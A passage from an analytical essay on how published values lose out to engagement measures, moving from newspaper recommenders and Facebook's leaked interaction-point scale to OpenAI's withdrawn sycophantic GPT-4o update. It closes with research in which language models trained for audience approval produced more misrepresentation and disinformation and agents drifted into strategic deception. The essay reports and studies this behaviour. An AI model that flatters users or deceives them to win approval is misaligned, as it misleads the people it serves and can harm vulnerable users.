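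The effect of this power depends on which decisions it covers. Editors can reserve places at the top of the page to make sure that everyone sees a few stories a day. An importance rating can influence every position on the page, but three quarters of the Scandinavian recommenders did not use one. At MedieHuset, editors would have controlled the top of the page while data scientists in the marketing department chose which behaviour the software learned from. The editors might have felt in control with little influence over most of what people saw.

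Kareem and colleagues also cite research by Annelien Smets and colleagues, who interviewed 11 media professionals in Flanders and found that recommenders take shape through communication between several groups. Editors who want to influence a recommender therefore need to be present when a group decides details that seem technical, such as which clicks to count.

Reporters have much less say, especially over recommenders run by other companies. In *It's just a robot that looks at numbers* (2023), Alaqabawy, Satwani and colleagues interviewed nine journalists from publications in Colorado and Texas. The journalists complained that recommenders favoured popular or sensational stories over careful original reporting. One wished people knew that in a list of top stories, "top does not mean most important".

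These journalists had no way to tell a platform that a story mattered. When a well-reported article attracted few readers, one newsroom would try a different headline or send alerts at different times, without knowing whether this would help. Some feared that rewriting headlines to attract clicks compromised their work. These accounts come from a small group of journalists who couldn't inspect the systems they described, so they are better evidence of how journalists react to a recommender than of how it ranks stories.

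### Values that help the business

A value is more likely to be built into a recommender if staff believe it also attracts or keeps readers. Journalists at FD wanted the recommender to include surprise because, as one put it, people who are not surprised do not come back. Data scientists and product managers at FD and NZZ thought personal relevance encouraged people to read more often and pay for a subscription. A product team member told Kareem and colleagues that too many articles about wars could reduce visits, which gives a publisher a commercial reason to offer a mix of subjects.

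Commercial interests can even protect editors' control. Møller found that Scandinavian newspapers funded by advertising were especially likely to consider the front page too important to the business to automate. Bastian and colleagues report that both FD and NZZ saw their values as a way to stand out from competitors. An FD journalist recalled with pride that, after the attack on the French satirical magazine Charlie Hebdo, FD was the only Dutch newspaper to fill its front page with a picture of a broken pen and a commentary.

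*A Balancing Act* (2025), based on interviews with 36 media professionals in Switzerland and the Netherlands, describes organisations that follow what other publishers and technology platforms do with recommenders while also trying to distinguish themselves from them. Trying to be different could help editorial values, since a newspaper that ranks stories exactly as a social media platform does gives people little reason to pay for it. But those values could suffer if a publisher copies a competitor's measure of success along with its methods.

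A commercial argument may support only part of a value. Concern that readers will tire of war coverage justifies a wider mix of subjects, but not the inclusion of minority voices. It could also lead a publisher to play down a war even when it is the day's most important news. The Globe and Mail scores articles partly on how well they attract and keep subscribers, which is closer to the newspaper's interests than clicks alone. Yet its editors also give investigative series a prominent place regardless of readers' immediate interest, which suggests that the score alone would not give these stories enough prominence.

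### What interviews cannot show

Interviews can identify reasons a value was dropped, but they can't measure the effect on readers. Business rules are evidently common, for example, but they may change half of the recommendations or only one in a thousand. A team could find out by generating the same lists with and without the rules. The claims about surprise and subscriptions are beliefs that a newspaper would have to test.

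Interviewees may also leave things out. Møller warns that the Scandinavian interviewees were responsible for introducing the recommenders and may not have represented the rest of the newsroom. Kareem and colleagues found participants through their own contacts and referrals, and talked mainly to technical staff in Europe and North America. An engineer who says the team had no time may be describing a manager's decision not to give the work any time, and an editor might give a different account.

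The questions can also influence the answers. Bastian and colleagues sensibly asked people to name values before showing them the cards, but someone who picks a card may never have raised that value in a meeting. All seven journalists in their study worked at FD, so where journalists disagreed with product managers, it is hard to know whether the same disagreement existed at NZZ.

Observation avoids some of these problems. Schjøtt Hansen and Hartley saw that editors seldom questioned the choice of data, which the editors might not have thought to mention in an interview. But they followed only one publisher, and during the pandemic they could attend meetings only online. Their fieldwork also ended before the project failed, and Gartry learned of this only by asking Hartley years later.

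Abandoned projects are probably underrepresented in this research, because the people who worked on a cancelled recommender may have moved to other jobs, while one in daily use still has a team that can describe it. Those who remain may remember the reasons differently once they know how the project ended. Internal messages and reports written at the time would be better evidence of what people knew and which options they rejected, but companies rarely publish them voluntarily.

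## Facebook's records: a stated value that became an engagement score

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave US authorities a large collection of the company's internal messages. They include memos in which employees proposed changes to the News Feed, the personalised list of posts each user sees, and notes on why managers rejected some of the proposals. Researchers who interview newsroom staff rarely learn about decisions in this much detail.

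The collection contains only what one employee copied, and journalists received it in redacted form. Gizmodo published 37 of the files, and *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists their titles. Gizmodo left out two parts of a series on the metric discussed in this section because they contained sensitive information. An employee who wrote an alarmed memo may also have received a convincing reply that nobody leaked.

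Facebook also differs from a newspaper because it ranks news that other organisations publish. An editor can improve a weak story or commission a better one, but Facebook could change only how many people saw a story. The stories competed in the same feed with family photos and political posts.

### From well-being to points

In January 2018 Facebook said it would change its ranking to encourage "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, described the aim as more connection with people and less "consuming media in isolation". Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the change would improve users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. By the end of the month, the company was presenting a drop in time spent as a sign of success, according to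 *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018).

Facebook had a second, less publicised motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and that employees feared people might eventually stop using the site. The two motives would conflict over anything that produced more comments without making people better off.

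The team had little more than a month to turn the aim into a number. Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* how the team surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. People cared more about who responded to them than about the kind of response, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. The team also ran experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The points therefore partly measured what kept people posting, and keeping them posting was the company's commercial problem.

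For the first half of 2018, the scale was as follows.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people's only connection was belonging to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. (Hagey and Horwitz list a reply to an invitation at 5 points and an RSVP at 30, so the two accounts of the documents differ on this.) A reshare with a few words added earned as much as a comment, even though many people in the survey had placed little value on reshares.

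These points measured the success of the change, while the full ranking formula combined weighted predictions of each user's interactions with many other factors. But a team that had to raise the total number of points had good reason to give higher rankings to posts that would earn them.

In an invented example, two posts each attract 150 interactions. Friends respond to a photo of a new baby, and strangers argue under an article about immigration. Interactions between friends count in full.

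| | Baby photo | Immigration article |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 120 × 1 = 120 | 20 × 1 = 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 20 "love" × 5 = 100 | 40 "angry" × 5 = 200 |
| Reshares without text | 0 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Significant comments | 10 × 30 = 300 | 70 × 30 = 2,100 |
| Sum | 520 | 2,420 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **520** | **726** |

The article wins despite the discount for strangers. It would still win, with 666 points, if angry reactions counted for nothing, because most of its points come from long comments. The formula gives a five-word insult the same value as a message of congratulations.

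### What happened after the change

Publishers noticed what the new ranking rewarded. In autumn 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while articles on self-care and animals struggled. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", he wrote. Peretti had a motive to complain, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, but Facebook's own analysis supported part of his argument. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and saw the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites.

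Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80% because of the new ranking. The party had an interest in blaming Facebook, but its estimate fits Goodhart's law. Once parties and publishers had changed what they posted, Facebook's software was choosing from a different set of posts.

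The angry reaction attracted the most attention. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic language or low-quality news. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the article's emphasis on anger, since Facebook had given all five new reactions the same extra weight. The objection is fair, because in 2020 users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so with equal weights "love" earned about 26 times as many points. But angry reactions dominated many news publishers' pages, according to a 2019 report recalled by Nieman Lab (2021), and Fox News received the most.

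Reactions are also hard to interpret. Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use the angry button to show they disliked something, but this led Facebook to show similar posts more often. The user feedback used to train ChatGPT poses a related problem.

Facebook did measure well-being, the value it had started from. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 2018 survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between those who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Another test that year found a 0.5% rise in the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction. These results don't prove that the change was harmless, because publishers and political parties had altered their posts, and the comparison group saw those posts too.

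The commercial results were clearer. The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Accounts conflict on how it affected the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, while Metz describes a 2019 internal note that recorded a rise in time spent looking at the feed.

In India, where the new ranking reduced daily use on Android phones, employees proposed relying less on MSI and showing more recommended video. By September 2018, Facebook had identified 11 countries for a mixture of the two. Zuckerberg had justified the change partly on the grounds that watching video passively was harmful, yet the company was willing to bring back more video where use fell.

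### Which fixes Facebook adopted

Employees proposed several corrections. One concerned "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing its influence on political and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

The team then asked to extend it to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who presented the proposal to Zuckerberg, wrote afterwards that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The change was meant to correct a fault in MSI, yet its launch depended on its effect on MSI. Arguments under divisive posts earned points, so a fix that reduced those arguments would probably lower the total even if it worked as intended.

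The weight of emoji reactions changed more slowly.

1. In 2018 Facebook cut every reaction from five times the value of a like to four.
2. In 2019 employees proposed giving "angry" and some other reactions no more weight than a like, or none. Managers rejected the worldwide version at the last minute. A staff member later explained that the company had been wary of treating emotions differently.
3. In 2020, after further research found that people disliked receiving angry reactions, Facebook cut every reaction to 1.5.
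4. That September it set "angry" to 0 and raised "love" and "sad" to 2.

Before the last step, employees asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. After that step, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before, despite fears that activity would fall. Facebook changed other weights at about the same time, for example by no longer counting single-character comments, so the change to the angry reaction's weight may not account for the whole improvement.

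Facebook also tried to demote some harmful posts by halving their ranking scores, but this correction failed when the scores were very high. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high still ranked first after its score was halved.

Facebook disputes that MSI was a radical change. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company had already used likes, comments and shares, had run three tests of the new scale at various strengths before launch, and kept refining it. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. In written answers to the US Senate, Facebook (2021) said it would not consider a team successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic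 content. The rule is sensible for new features, but it doesn't specify how much engagement the company would give up to reduce an existing problem.

In 2021 Facebook went further on politics and stopped ranking political posts higher when people were likely to comment on or share them. Backstrom said that for such sensitive subjects, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

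### News quality after the 2020 election

Facebook also had a measure much closer to an editorial value, a secret "news ecosystem quality" score that it assigned to publishers based on signals about their journalism. The score normally played a minor part in ranking. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that Zuckerberg agreed to increase its weight several days after the US presidential election in November 2020, when false claims of fraud were spreading. CNN, The New York Times and NPR became more visible, while hyperpartisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible.

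Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of the team that dealt with harmful content, said there had never been a plan to make the change permanent. Facebook confirmed in a later New York Times report, carried by the Deccan Herald, that it had reversed the change. A spokesman called the change a temporary measure against inaccurate claims about the election and said Facebook still made sure people saw authoritative news.

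The company's account is plausible, since it had spent months preparing emergency measures for a disputed election. Neither report shows that the higher weight reduced usage, or that Facebook removed it for that reason. But the decision shows that Facebook could give quality more weight within days when managers thought the situation was serious enough.

An experiment from the same month is better evidence of how usage affected decisions. Facebook had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and trained a model to predict which ones they would call bad. Demoting those posts reduced objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in the feed than the first version but did not reduce usage, and managers approved it. A spokesman said Facebook never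 changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, but that effect could still have been decisive.

Employees also said that policy executives had blocked or limited other measures because those measures would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen denied this. He said that one tool had been less effective than hoped and that another could have penalised publishers for hateful comments by their followers.

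Outside evidence suggests that the temporary weighting had a modest effect. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1.3 million Americans' web browsing, which found fewer daily visits to low-quality publishers but little change in their monthly traffic. Facebook kept trying other signals. In January 2021, it updated its page on original reporting (Facebook, 2020) to say that articles without original reporting would get less distribution. In a later note on the page, the company said it was removing a signal because it "did not have a significant effect on the news ecosystem".

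Facebook then made news in general less prominent. Talaga and colleagues analysed 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations from 2016 to February 2025. Reactions to these posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the organisations did not post less. Reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of shops and sports leagues, rose over the same period. Reactions are only a proxy for how many people saw a post, but the contrast makes it unlikely that a general loss of interest in Facebook explains the fall. Low-quality sources lost the most, and also gained the most after January 2025, when Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped holding back political content.

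That reversal is still the most recent change to news ranking for which there is evidence on this scale, and the data end a few weeks after it. The leaked weights are even older, so they don't show how much Meta's ranking rewards comments or publisher quality in 2026.

### What people click and what they say they want

Outsiders can compare a platform's ranking with what users say they want without access to the ranking formula. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered questions about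 every tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

The table gives the difference between the engagement-based tweets and the newest ones in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
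| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people wanted overall but a poor one for politics. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study covers only a little over two weeks. But the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and each person rated both sets of tweets, which makes the comparison strong.

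Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by their answers about what they wanted to see. The top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side remained about as common as under Twitter's ranking. A newsroom that followed the deliberative model could not simply replace clicks with stated preferences, because readers may prefer not to hear from their opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this loss of tweets from the other side. The idea is promising but not yet a tested design, because the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to rank.

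Replies are a possible cause of the mismatch, according to a newer study. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. People's values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but negatively with the values that X's ranking promoted (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

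Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies matched them much less. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, close to the 30-to-1 ratio in Facebook's scale. People often reply to posts they object to, so the software may learn to show them more such posts. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people.

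### Short-term engagement and long-term retention

Facebook's managers feared that fixes would drive people away. Cunningham and colleagues examined this fear at a one-day workshop with 18 researchers and practitioners, including representatives of seven large platforms, and combined what participants reported with public and leaked evidence. Their main measure was retention, or whether people keep choosing to use a platform.

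Ranking by predicted engagement raises usage. When researchers gave some users feeds in roughly chronological order in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. But adding measures of quality to the ranking can raise retention further, though the benefit may take time to appear.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures for a test group | about 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | lower activity after two years |
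| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| YouTube added watch time to clicks as its target in 2012 | fewer clicks | higher retention |

Platforms usually decide releases with experiments that last one or two weeks. A team looking only at activity over that period would probably have made the wrong choice in all three cases. But these examples come from companies with huge numbers of users, and a company has more reason to talk about a quality measure that eventually helped it than about one that never did. The examples show that an early loss may be temporary, but not that every editorial value will eventually make up for the loss it causes.

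Another option is to ask users about individual posts, which five of the seven platforms already did. Few people answer, so a model has to predict what everyone else would say. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and real answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. Even so, when Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political posts in a 15-day test, views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms reported that predicted survey answers were associated with retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

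Effects on well-being or polarisation are harder to detect because changes in ranking typically move these measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. A test would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and more for a smaller one. Meta can easily survey that many people, but few newspapers can.

Platforms also let users adjust their feeds. Facebook introduced "see more" and "see less" options in 2022. On most platforms, only a few percent of users used any control other than choosing whom to follow, but their feedback can still improve the ranking for others. Facebook trained a model on signals such as clicks on the X that hides a post. When it used the model in ranking, inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%.

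Default settings matter much more than whether people have a control. An internal Meta document from 2021 compared two ways of letting people hide like counts. Only 0.72% turned the setting on when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. Those figures are five years old and concern likes, not news, but a newsroom that offers readers more political coverage as an optional setting can expect most of them never to change it.

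## AI developers' reports: written values and the signals that train models

Facebook once counted an angry reaction in a post's favour even when the person who clicked it meant to object. ChatGPT users can also react to answers, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025 its developer, OpenAI, added a new training signal based on these ratings. Within days the company had to withdraw a version of the chatbot that flattered people and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's two reports describe how other considerations outweighed one of its published values during training and again at release.

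### How a written principle reaches a model

A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its AI model should behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its version a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people. The Spec contains a few rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override, many defaults that users can change, and short examples of good and bad answers. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer supplies the plan, while the bad one first asks the user to justify the venture.

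The Spec influences the model through training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Engineers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on ideal answers written by people or other models. The model then answers many prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A score may come from people who compare answers or from software trained to predict their choices. It may also come from an AI rater that receives a written principle and picks the answer that fits it better, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022.

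OpenAI combines several signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. Their relative weights matter for the same reason λ matters in a news ranking. The five steps from a stated value to a running system therefore have close counterparts in AI development.

| Step | News recommender | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a value | editorial mission | model specification |
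| Defining its measure | diversity score, editors' ratings | raters' instructions, example answers, test questions |
| Giving it weight | term in the ranking formula | weight of each reward signal |
| Deciding on release | offline tests, editors' review, A/B tests | offline tests, staff trials, safety tests, A/B tests |
| Tracking success | clicks, visits, subscriptions | ratings, return visits, subscriptions |

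In April 2025, OpenAI's safety tests could block a model's launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress over time, so a model could become less truthful without failing any test it had to pass.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. The April update combined several changes, including better use of people's feedback, memory of earlier chats and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of honesty). The new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably added to the problem, because people sometimes prefer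 agreeable answers.

Some invented numbers show how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose a user asks about their plan to spend their savings on a poor business idea. Under the primary signal, an honest answer scores 3 points more than a flattering one. The thumbs signal favours the flattering answer by 1.5 points, and two other changes favour it by 1 point each. The honest answer still scores higher after any two of these changes, but with all three, the flattering answer leads by half a point. Training then rewards flattery in thousands of similar conversations, so even a small difference in scores can make the model habitually flattering. OpenAI has not disclosed the real weights, and it presented its explanation as an early assessment.

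The update did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before release, which it calls "vibe checks". Some said the model felt slightly off, but according to OpenAI they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

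OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to hold back a popular update because of a few people's subjective impressions. They released it on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

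OpenAI's earlier and shorter report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to excessive attention to short-term feedback. It also describes OpenAI's normal practice of using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply the principles in the Model Spec. A rating shows whether someone liked an answer. If engineers treat it as evidence that the answer followed the Spec, approval replaces the written value at the second step, before anyone chooses a weight.

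The company promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give staff trials more influence.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a version before release.
- It would give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training.
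- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise addresses the decision that went wrong. But OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, or how strongly, to stop a release, whereas the BBC's editors had agreed in advance how many bad recommendations they would accept. Long-term satisfaction is also a form of approval, and someone may stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that never contradicts them. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully solving the problem would require more substantial changes to how developers train models.

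### Return visits and the choice of version

A later New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gave a less favourable account of the release. It reports that in March, before the update, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

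The Decoder summarises their findings on the April decision. Daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Of the candidates for the update, one called "HH" did best in A/B tests because people came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone tried HH, found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers released it anyway.

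The newspaper's account conflicts with OpenAI's statement that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The difference matters because vague unease is easier to overlook than a specific warning about a fault named in the Model Spec. Some of the newspaper's many inside sources may have wanted to distance themselves from the decision, and OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as vague. In both accounts, though, favourable user data outweighed the judgement of the staff responsible for assessing the model's behaviour.

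The case also complicates the argument for judging news recommenders by return visits instead of clicks. Regular visits predict whether people keep a newspaper subscription, but people may return to a chatbot because it solved their problem, because it praises them or because they have come to depend on it. A return rate counts all these visits equally. A short A/B test also can't show whether people who return will be glad they did a year later.

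The Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show why a developer can't treat excessive agreement as a minor style problem. They don't measure the harm done by HH, which was available for less than a week and whose replacement also had problems with sycophancy. They also can't establish how many crises would have happened without the chatbot.

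In October 2025, The Decoder reports, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over what he called the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever seen. Users were not connecting emotionally with the newer and safer GPT-5, and OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. It brought back a warmer tone and let people customise the chatbot's personality. A warmer model need not flatter people again, but a target for daily users gives a team no reason to prefer honest warmth to flattery.

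### What developers say they optimise for

Between the withdrawal and the Code Orange, OpenAI explained its aims in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It said it cared less about clicks or time spent than about whether people did what they came to do, and it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," the company wrote. It also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness, and expected those who got real help to subscribe for the long term. Newspapers use the same reasoning, with the same weakness, when they treat loyalty as evidence of good journalism.

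OpenAI has since made a more formal commitment in a section of the Model Spec called "No other objectives", where it says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The commitment became more important in January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT and said they would not influence the answers. The word "non-beneficial" leaves the company to judge which extra time benefits people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also openly lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as a goal. That goal can support honesty, as it did once the public noticed the flattery, but it protects less against faults that nobody notices.

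In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains them:

- Faithfulness to human intent means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- Harm minimisation means respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable results of an action.
- Honesty and transparency mean telling the truth about the model's knowledge, actions and doubts.
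- Human agency means helping people to understand their situation and make their own decisions.
- Care means considering everyone affected, respecting social and professional norms, and producing dependable work.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on how this applies to approval: a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people when they most need its abilities, but one that privately decides what they "really" want takes away their choice. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, then leave the decision to them. Editors face a similar dilemma when they weigh what readers click against what they think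 readers ought to know. Unlike a ranked list, a chatbot can raise the issue in conversation.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution takes a similar position on engagement. It says Claude should not flatter people or try to maximise engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic emphasises the model's character, while OpenAI emphasises principles and rules of action.

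These statements don't establish what governs training or release. Evidence about training would include the reward signals and their weights, but OpenAI's reports on GPT-4o name only some of the signals and none of the weights. Evidence about release would be a version that users liked but the company held back because of its behaviour. In the one decision that both OpenAI and the Times describe, OpenAI released the popular version. Outsiders can't settle the matter by reading a chatbot's answers either, because a closing offer to draft a follow-up email would be worded the same whether it saves someone time or just prolongs the conversation.

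OpenAI publishes some evidence about the results of training. Its Model Spec Evals aim to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few test scenarios for each. The company reports that newer models comply better, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by rules written after their release. It also gives reasons why models still depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. When OpenAI published the five values, it again said that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

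### Experiments on training for an audience

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it can't show how much harm comes from rewarding approval. El and Zou (2025) isolated that factor in simulations in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. Another model played 20 audience members with different biographies, who chose between pairs of messages.

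The researchers trained each model on the messages that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The trained models then competed with their original versions on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. With text feedback, the trained versions won 50.5% to 57.5% of the comparisons. A separate model checked every message for harmful content, and the table gives the share of messages with each kind of harm.

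| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populism | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one case, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died.

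El and Zou report these changes as relative increases, which can make small differences look large. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing means that Llama went from misrepresenting about 23 products out of 1,024 to about 27. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is more substantial, from about 17 posts to 49. Their summary also combines results from different models. It pairs the 14.0% rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the version of Llama with that gain misrepresented products only 5.7% more often. The election figures pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in harm.

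The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described audience members by demographic details such as age and income instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly, although the models generally gained at least as much approval as before. Training for approval therefore doesn't always increase harm, and a developer would have to test for each kind of harm separately.

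Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This supports the simulation as a guide to what persuades buyers. The comparisons did not cover the other two tasks. El and Zou note that real users might penalise false claims because they can draw on outside knowledge. They also count populism as a harm in itself, which supporters of the critical model of democracy might dispute.

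Later studies of related situations had mixed results. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents that competed in a simulated bidding contest drifted towards deception without being told to deceive. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also found strategic deception among bargaining agents, and identifies a risk in training such agents to maximise financial gain. But in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of training towards business goals raised one model's deception rate by only 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. A second model deceived in 21% of cases before training, 23% to 25% after business-directed training and 17% to 18% after training for honesty. The training was brief, so a longer run could have a stronger effect. If the result for honesty holds up, developers can also use rewards to reduce deception.

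### Where the comparison with news recommenders fails

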